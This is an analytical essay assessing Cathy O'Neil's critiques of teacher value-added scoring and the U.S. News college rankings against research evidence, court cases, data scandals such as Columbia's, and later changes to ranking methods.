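Noisy scores could still be worth using if students gained from the dismissals. In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2013), the economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff studied the effects of Washington's IMPACT system as a whole. Teachers with 250 points or more were rated "effective". Those just below were rated "minimally effective" and would lose their jobs if they did not improve within a year. A teacher with 249 points is hardly different from one with 250, so Dee and Wyckoff could compare teachers on either side of the line almost as if a lottery had decided who faced the threat of dismissal.

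The threat of dismissal had no clear effect after IMPACT's first year. In the summer of 2011, after the second year, the district carried out the threat for the first time, dismissing Sarah Wysocki among others. About 20 percent of teachers just above the cutoff for the threat left the district after that year, and the share was 11 percentage points higher just below it. Threatened teachers who stayed scored 12.6 IMPACT points (0.27 standard deviations) more the next year than they otherwise would have, enough to move a teacher from about the 10th percentile to the 15th. At the other end of the scale, teachers who needed one more good year to earn a permanent raise gained 10.9 points, though this result weakens when the comparison includes only teachers close to the cutoff for that incentive.

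These gains are in IMPACT scores, not in what students learned. They could come from better teaching, but also from lessons tailored to the observers' checklist or from observers scoring a threatened colleague leniently, possibilities that Dee and Wyckoff take seriously. The design also cannot show whether the teachers the district fired were bad at their jobs, because it compares teachers who narrowly faced a threat with teachers who narrowly escaped it. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal reviewer of education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked information on attrition and on how similar the two groups were at the start.

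James and Wyckoff found in *Teacher Evaluation and Teacher Turnover* that turnover in Washington generally improved teaching quality and student achievement. The more effective teachers seldom left, and those who did rarely gave the evaluation system as a reason. This is evidence against O'Neil's suggestion that such systems drive good teachers out of poor schools. But it cannot settle a case like Wysocki's, because a good teacher with a wrongly low rating would appear in the data as ineffective, and her departure would look like an improvement.

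### The national result

Most states changed their teacher evaluation systems over the same period, under pressure from the Obama administration, but not all at once. Researchers can therefore compare students before and after each state's reform to see whether it made a difference. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues did this in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy Microeconomics* in 2025. Their data covered 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire*. On average, the reforms did not raise students' test scores. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of even 0.015 standard deviations, which would lift a student in the middle of the distribution by about half a percentile point.

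An average of zero can hide successes in some states. The Hechinger Report, describing an earlier version of the study, wrote that results rose in about six states and fell in about six others. Among so many states, a few would be likely to rise and a few to fall by chance, just as some teachers' scores do, though some states may have run their systems well. Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that more rigorous systems, or any particular design feature, did better.

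Washington's results may have differed partly because the Washington study measured IMPACT scores, while the national study measured student results. But Washington also carried out policies that most states only announced. It dismissed 3.8 percent of its teachers a year for low ratings, paid large bonuses and raises to the top-rated ones, and provided coaches. In 2011–12 it rated 15 percent of its teachers ineffective or minimally effective. Elsewhere, 90 to 99 percent of teachers were typically still rated effective or better under the new systems, according to New York Times figures that O'Neil discussed on mathbabe in March 2013. O'Neil thought this was good news because it meant that districts were not trusting the scores blindly. It also means that the national study mostly tested systems in which few teachers had much reason to fear a low rating.

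Bleiberg and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including that the reforms met political opposition, that local districts had limited capacity, and that most states made teaching a less secure job without raising pay. Their result is a serious argument against the reforms as states carried them out. It doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate, since an accurate measure would also have no effect if nobody acted on it.

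### Appeals and court cases

O'Neil's complaint that teachers had almost no chance of winning an appeal is not entirely accurate for Washington. In IMPACT's first year, 85 of the 436 teachers in Dee and Wyckoff's sample who were initially rated "minimally effective" got the rating overturned. The next year, only 3 of 303 did. Dee and Wyckoff think the district had become less flexible. The figures include teachers without value-added scores, so they don't show how often teachers successfully challenged the model itself.

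Two groups of plaintiffs took that challenge to court. In May 2016 Sheri Lederman, a teacher on Long Island, won a case against New York State over her rating. In her 2017 Bloomberg View column, O'Neil writes that the judge found the state's rating system "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase courts use for an official decision without a rational basis. The decision was narrower than that and did not oblige the state to stop scoring other teachers. Morisy (2016), in *New York State or New York City Value Added Measures for Teachers*, a public records request, describes it as holding that the growth measurements were arbitrary "as to the complaining teacher". Morisy, whose request came three years after O'Neil's own, asked for the software and any studies of whether the scores were accurate.

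Houston's school district had used value-added scores for bonuses and dismissals. In the Houston case, teachers argued that the formula was so secret and complex that it denied them due process, the right to a fair chance to contest a decision before a public employer takes away their job. The May 2017 ruling was a partial win for the teachers, because the judge let the due process claim go to trial but did not decide it. In her column, O'Neil counts the ruling as a win.

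The Houston argument is the legal version of O'Neil's point about the standard of evidence. Publishing the method, as Washington did, would only partly address that argument, because teachers still could not check their own scores.

### After the federal incentives

Washington and Houston chose to tie teachers' jobs to scores, but many states did so because the federal government paid them to. Race to the Top, the Obama administration's grant competition, offered more than $4 billion, and at least 70 of the 500 points in an application depended on linking teachers' evaluations to their students' results, according to Corcoran. In 2015 Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which, O'Neil writes, removed the incentives for value-added scoring. In her column she welcomed the act and the two court cases as signs that the model's "reign of terror" might be ending.

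O'Neil also suggests in the column that the scores may be partly to blame for a national teacher shortage, but she cites no evidence for this. She writes that nobody had paid adequate attention to how the system affected the quality and motivation of teachers overall, although Dee and Wyckoff had published a study of nearly that question in 2013.

States moved away from value-added scores more slowly than the column implies. Bitler and colleagues cite a count showing that, in the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states that had revised their evaluation systems used value-added scores or a similar measure of student growth. In 2019 they still described value-added as a widely used measure of teachers' performance, partly because it is cheap. The test results already exist, while observers need training and have to visit every classroom.

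## College rankings: O'Neil's charge, the defence and the record since

Teacher scores spread largely because the federal government paid states to use them, but nobody paid colleges to care about the U.S. News rankings. In her book, O'Neil argues that the rankings did harm because so many people believed them. She calls them a weapon of math destruction, though she concedes that they are less opaque than many of her other cases.

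The ranking began in 1983, when U.S. News & World Report, then a struggling newsmagazine, asked university presidents for their opinions of other institutions. Stanford came first among national universities and Amherst among liberal arts colleges. Many presidents thought their own colleges deserved better and told the editors to look at the data. In 1988 the magazine switched to a formula. About three quarters of a college's score came from proxies, things easy to count that stand in for something hard to measure. They included entrance-test scores, acceptance rates, graduation rates and the share of alumni who gave money. The rest still came from the opinions of college officials.

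Washington Monthly's *Playing With Numbers* (2000) reported that the rankings issue outsold an ordinary weekly issue by about 40 percent. It also noted that the rankings made fine distinctions, placing St. Mary's College of California eighth among western regional colleges, just ahead of Mt. St. Mary's College.

### Why a college can improve and still fall

*Criteria Rankings* (Peterson, 2007) gives the main weights of that period. Reputation counted for 25 percent. Presidents, provosts and admissions deans rated the other colleges in their category from 1 to 5, or said they did not know enough to judge. Another 20 percent depended on how many freshmen returned and how many students graduated within six years.

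Percentages and dollars cannot be added together, so U.S. News first converts each measure to a common scale, as UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking* explains. The usual way to do this is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the college's figure, m is the average for all colleges and s is the standard deviation. The total is then

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

with a weight w for each measure. Suppose a college raises its graduation rate from 70 to 73 percent while the average rises from 65 to 70. If s is 10 points, the college's z falls from 0.5 to 0.3. It graduates more of its students than before and loses ground.

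Something like this happened to Texas Christian University. It slid from 97th to 113th in the three years to 2008, although its chancellor, Victor Boschini, insisted that retention, fundraising and the rest were all improving. O'Neil calls the result an arms race, since every college has to keep improving the same fifteen or so numbers to stay where it is. She compares it to putting a whole country on one diet, which would be bad for bean farmers and for anyone who needs to eat differently. In this argument the ranking's scale matters more than the quality of its formula. Schrag read the chapter the same way, and thought the side effects of the competition were a bigger problem than any errors in the ranking.

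### Lying, optimizing and buying

Proxies are also open to gaming. O'Neil imagines a manager who hires marketers by counting their Twitter followers. Once applicants find out, they can buy followers for $19.95, and the count becomes useless.

Some of her real cases are much worse than others. Some colleges lied. Claremont McKenna in California and Bucknell in Pennsylvania sent U.S. News inflated SAT scores. Iona College in New York admitted in 2011 that its employees had falsified nearly everything, from test scores to alumni giving, and U.S. News estimated that this had lifted it from 50th to 30th among regional colleges in the Northeast. These cases show that the magazine was not checking its data, but not that its measures were bad, because people can lie about good measures too.

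Baylor University paid for students it had already admitted to retake the SAT, which broke no rule. This is the purest example of gaming in the chapter, because the retests could raise Baylor's average score without changing its students or teaching.

The two-year-old mathematics department at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia came seventh in a 2014 U.S. News ranking of the world's universities, just behind Harvard's. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Berkeley, found that the university had offered widely cited mathematicians $72,000 to work there for three weeks a year. They also had to change their affiliation on the citation website that U.S. News used, so that the university could count their papers. This global ranking relied on citations and was separate from the ranking of American colleges, so the case provides little evidence of how those colleges treat undergraduates.

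Texas Christian's recovery is harder to classify. The university set out to raise $250 million and had raised $434 million by 2009. It spent $100 million of that on a central mall and a student union, and put more money into football. Its team then went undefeated and won the Rose Bowl. Winning teams attract applicants. Applications to Boston College rose 30 percent within two years of a famous touchdown pass by Doug Flutie. By 2015 Texas Christian had climbed to 76th. O'Neil concedes that the university may well have improved, since most of the proxies reflect quality to some degree.

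### How much the acceptance rate mattered

More applications help a college look selective. If it receives 10,000 applications and makes 5,000 offers, its acceptance rate is 50 percent. If a good football season brings in 5,000 more applications and the college still makes 5,000 offers, the rate falls to 33 percent, though the teaching has not changed.

O'Neil also blames this measure for the decline of the safety school, a college where a strong applicant could once count on a place. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 offers go to outstanding applicants. Only 5 percent of them will enrol, compared with 25 percent of the others. If the college rejects all 1,000, it loses the 50 best students it would have had, but it can replace them by making 200 more offers to weaker applicants. It then fills the same number of seats with 4,200 offers, and its acceptance rate drops to 42 percent.

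Under the formula in force when the book came out, however, rejecting the best applicants was a poor strategy, because it sacrificed test scores to improve the acceptance rate, which counted for much less. Adams (2013), in *U.S. News College Rankings Focus More on Outcomes*, reports that U.S. News had cut the weight of all measures of incoming students from 15 to 12.5 percent. Test scores supplied about 8 percent of the total, and the acceptance rate supplied 1.25 percent, a tenth of the weight for incoming students. If acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, going from 50 to 33 percent improves a college's z-score on that measure by 0.83 and its total by about 0.01. Reputation made up a quarter of the total, so a gain of 0.04 standard deviations in reputation would have been worth as much.

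Extra applications could still help by letting a college choose students with higher scores, and administrators may have cared about selectivity for its own sake. But O'Neil gives the acceptance rate far more importance than the formula did. U.S. News removed the acceptance rate from the formula in September 2018. Dobush (2018), in *U.S. News & World Report’s 2019 College Rankings Prioritize Economic Diversity*, found that that year's revised rankings barely differed from the old ones.

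### The missing price

O'Neil thinks the formula's worst fault is that it left out tuition. She suggests that readers in 1988 would have trusted a new ranking only if Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and Yale came out near the top, so the editors looked for what those universities had in common. Counting cost would have let cheap colleges rank among them. She offers no testimony from the editors, so the motive is a plausible guess.

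Because the rankings left out price, a college could charge more, spend the money on things that counted, and rise. In *How Big Data Made Applying to College Tougher, Crueler, and More Expensive*, an article drawn from the chapter, O'Neil (2016) blames competing algorithms for keeping tuition rising. In the book she says tuition rose more than 500 percent between 1985 and 2013, nearly four times the rate of inflation, but adds that the rankings are not solely to blame.

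The rankings probably deserve only a small part of the blame for rising tuition. Tuition was rising faster than inflation before 1988. Public universities, which teach most American students, raised their prices partly because states cut their funding, as The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, noted in an otherwise admiring review. The ranking formula also rewarded spending per student on instruction, research and student services, but not on sports or dormitories. The climbing walls and stadiums in O'Neil's account could therefore improve a college's rank only indirectly, by attracting applicants.

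A related complaint is that the ranking favours the rich. Politico's *How U.S. News College Rankings Promote Economic Inequality on Campus* reports that more than 20 current and former college leaders and federal officials called the lack of poorer students a critical problem, and that many of them blamed the rankings. O'Neil describes the help with applications that wealthier families can buy. One firm charged $16,000 for a four-day course, and another would have charged a hypothetical student $25,931 if New York University admitted them. She is right that poorer applicants cannot afford such help. But there would be demand for it wherever a few famous colleges rejected most applicants, and Harvard was famous long before U.S. News began ranking colleges in 1983.

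### Morse's defence

Robert Morse, who has worked at U.S. News since 1976 and ran the rankings, told interviewers that they pushed colleges towards useful goals. He argued that students gain when a college graduates more of them or teaches them in smaller classes, whatever its motives. He admitted that the most relevant information, how much students learn at each college, was not available, and defended the proxies as the next best thing.

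His argument works well for some measures and badly for others. A college that hires tutors to raise its graduation rate helps its students. O'Neil answers that it could also raise the rate by dropping hard requirements in mathematics and foreign languages, and the formula would give the same credit for either. Lowering the acceptance rate has no similar benefit, because it means rejecting a larger share of applicants.

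John McGowan, who reviewed the book in MathBlog's *Book Review*, objected to her description of the ranking as "the de facto law of the land". He wrote that colleges could always have ignored it and sold themselves on low prices instead. He suspected that they were using the rankings as an excuse for raising prices, as companies often do with government rules. O'Neil would reply that a college that drops out alone loses applicants to those that stay in. The more strongly applicants respond to rank, the better that reply is.

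A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's review raised a different difficulty, that O'Neil objects to the opinion survey even though it brings human judgment into the formula. She says it protects famous names and rewards colleges for advertising to one another, and an admissions official at Texas Christian described getting such advertising in the mail. Her position is still awkward, because she recommends relying on human judgment to evaluate schoolteachers. The judges in the two cases differ in what they know, however, since a principal can sit in a teacher's classroom, while a provost may rate dozens of colleges without having visited them.

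### What rank does to a college

In *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith measured how applicants respond to U.S. News rankings by comparing colleges the magazine ranked by number with colleges it listed alphabetically. It published data on both. When the magazine printed ranks, moving up one place brought a college about 1 percent more applications. Differences in the same quality data had no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically. Applicants were responding to the number itself, which supports O'Neil's claim that a single column of figures displaced other ways of judging a college.

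A one percent change in applications per place is modest. A college with 10,000 applications and a 50 percent acceptance rate would, after rising ten places, get about 11,000 applications and accept 45 percent of them. A college president would care about a gain of that size, but slipping a few places would not ruin a college.

Rank also affects a college's reputation among other colleges. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, followed colleges over time and found that a published rank influenced later peer ratings, even after accounting for earlier reputation and changes in performance. So the officials who fill in the survey are partly repeating U.S. News's own earlier rankings. This is better evidence for a self-reinforcing loop than anything in O'Neil's chapter, because reputation counts for so much in the rankings.

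The loop need not be strong, however. Suppose that each place a college gains later brings it a further g places through applications and reputation. A first gain of 10 places then grows to

10 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.2, the college ends up 12.5 places higher and stops there. Small differences would grow without limit only if g were 1 or more, and O'Neil's statement that the ranking was "destiny" requires something close to that. Her own main example, Texas Christian, contradicts her statement. It was falling in 2008, when a vicious circle should have dragged it down further, but it recovered. Its later success did not keep raising its rank either. WBAP's *TCU Jumps, UT And Texas A&M Slide* (2026) lists it in 90th place this autumn, 14 places below its 2015 position, even after a gain.

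On tuition, the best test is Noah Askin and Matthew Bothner's *Status-Aspirational Pricing* (2016), which compared changes in rank with changes in price at American colleges from 2006 to 2012. After a sharp fall in rank, some colleges raised their tuition, mainly those that drew applicants from across the country or had expensive rivals. Askin and Bothner interpret this as an attempt to regain status by looking expensive. The finding partly supports O'Neil, since it shows that rank can affect price. But the effect was limited to certain colleges and followed a fall in rank, whereas she describes colleges spending money to rise.

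### Columbia's figures

In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*. Columbia had climbed from 18th in 1988 to 2nd. The university had told U.S. News that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from Columbia's public course listings that the real share was between 63 and 67 percent. He also found doubtful figures on faculty qualifications and spending.

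U.S. News withdrew Columbia's rank that July. In September Columbia acknowledged errors and revised its share of small classes to 57.1 percent, lower than Thaddeus had estimated. The magazine then ranked it 18th, using data from other sources. Columbia stopped submitting undergraduate data the following year, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students over the false figures.

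The affair confirms what O'Neil wrote about Iona, this time at a far more prestigious university, and again someone other than the magazine found the problem. It also shows why her concession about opacity is important. Thaddeus could check Columbia's claims because U.S. News disclosed what it counted and anyone could look up class sizes. Sarah Wysocki had no comparable way to check the score that led to her dismissal.

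### Withdrawals and a new formula

Yale Law School announced in November 2022 that it would no longer take part in U.S. News's law school ranking. Harvard and Georgetown followed, then several medical schools and some undergraduate colleges. According to Georgetown University, U.S. News said it would go on ranking schools that did not cooperate, so a college that refuses to fill in the forms, as McGowan recommended, can still be ranked.

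In September 2023 the magazine made what it called the most significant change of method in the ranking's history. It gave more weight to graduates' outcomes and to how well colleges serve poorer students, and it dropped class size, alumni giving and high school class standing. It had already reduced the weight of the last two in 2020, when it added measures of graduates' debt. Kelchen (2023), who edits the data for Washington Monthly's rival ranking, notes in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* that most of the data no longer came from the colleges. The change removed several of the easiest numbers to falsify, including the one that embarrassed Columbia. It also changed the ranks of colleges that had done nothing different. Tulane University in New Orleans fell from 44th to 73rd in one year.

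The opinion survey still supplies 20 percent of the score, according to Moody (2026) in *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes*. Kelchen reports that its response rate fell from 68 percent in 1989 to 48 percent in 2009 and 30.8 percent in 2023, and mentions that officials have long marked down their competitors.

In the latest edition, published in September 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took first place, which Princeton had held for 15 years. Princeton's president, Christopher Eisgruber, had earlier called the rankings a "slightly daft obsession", according to The Daily Beast's *College Toppled From No. 1 Ranking After 15-Year Run*. The formula now has 17 indicators. The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years* (2026) reports that a new one, "Earnings by Major", compares graduates' earnings after four years with those of people who studied similar subjects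 elsewhere.

O'Neil warned in her book that a ranking based on income would tempt colleges to close their education and social work departments, because teachers and social workers earn less than engineers. Comparing people within the same subject removes most of that temptation. But the new indicator replaced graduates' debt, which was the closest thing to price in the main formula. U.S. News judges affordability in a separate list of best-value public universities. In the main ranking, spending per student and faculty salaries still count in a college's favour, so O'Neil's complaint about cost applies as much now as it did in 2016.

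Many colleges still use the list to attract applicants, though some now decline to send data, according to The American Bazaar. Columbia tied for 12th this year, which suggests that a famous university loses little by withholding data. Less famous ones behave as O'Neil described. New College of Florida has dropped from 76th to 150th among liberal arts colleges since 2023, when the state's governor began a conservative overhaul of the college. Moody reports that the college's press release listed the measures on which it had improved and left out its overall rank. A spokesman blamed the opinion survey and said that the college was getting better by "every objective measure", much as Texas Christian's officials did in 2008.

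### The College Scorecard

O'Neil argues that any ranking formula could be gamed, so she does not want a better one. She points to law schools that hired their own graduates for temporary jobs just before the date for reporting how many were employed. President Obama proposed a new ranking during his second term, with measures that included affordability, the share of poor and minority students, and job placement. O'Neil was relieved when opposition from college presidents defeated it.

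She prefers the government's alternative, the College Scorecard, which the Education Department put online in 2015. Students can use it to look up the department's data on costs, graduation rates, debt and earnings, and decide which of these matter to them. It gives no overall score, so colleges have no single number to try to raise. O'Neil calls it the opposite of a weapon of math destruction. A weakness in her argument is that others can build a ranking from public data, and U.S. News now takes its earnings figures from the Scorecard.

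The site also lacks costs for individual programs. It gives only an average cost for each college, even though colleges had to report program costs to the department by October 2025, according to IHEP's *Updates to College Scorecard includes earnings info, but still lack program costs*. A student can see what a college's nursing graduates earn but not what the nursing degree costs.

Michael Hurwitz and Jonathan Smith (2018), in *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard*, compared where students sent their SAT scores before and after the Scorecard site opened. Once the earnings figures were public, a college received about 2.4 percent more scores for every 10 percent that its graduates earned above those of another college. The published costs and graduation rates made little difference. Nearly all of the response came from better-off students and well-resourced high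 schools, whose students already had the most help in choosing a college.
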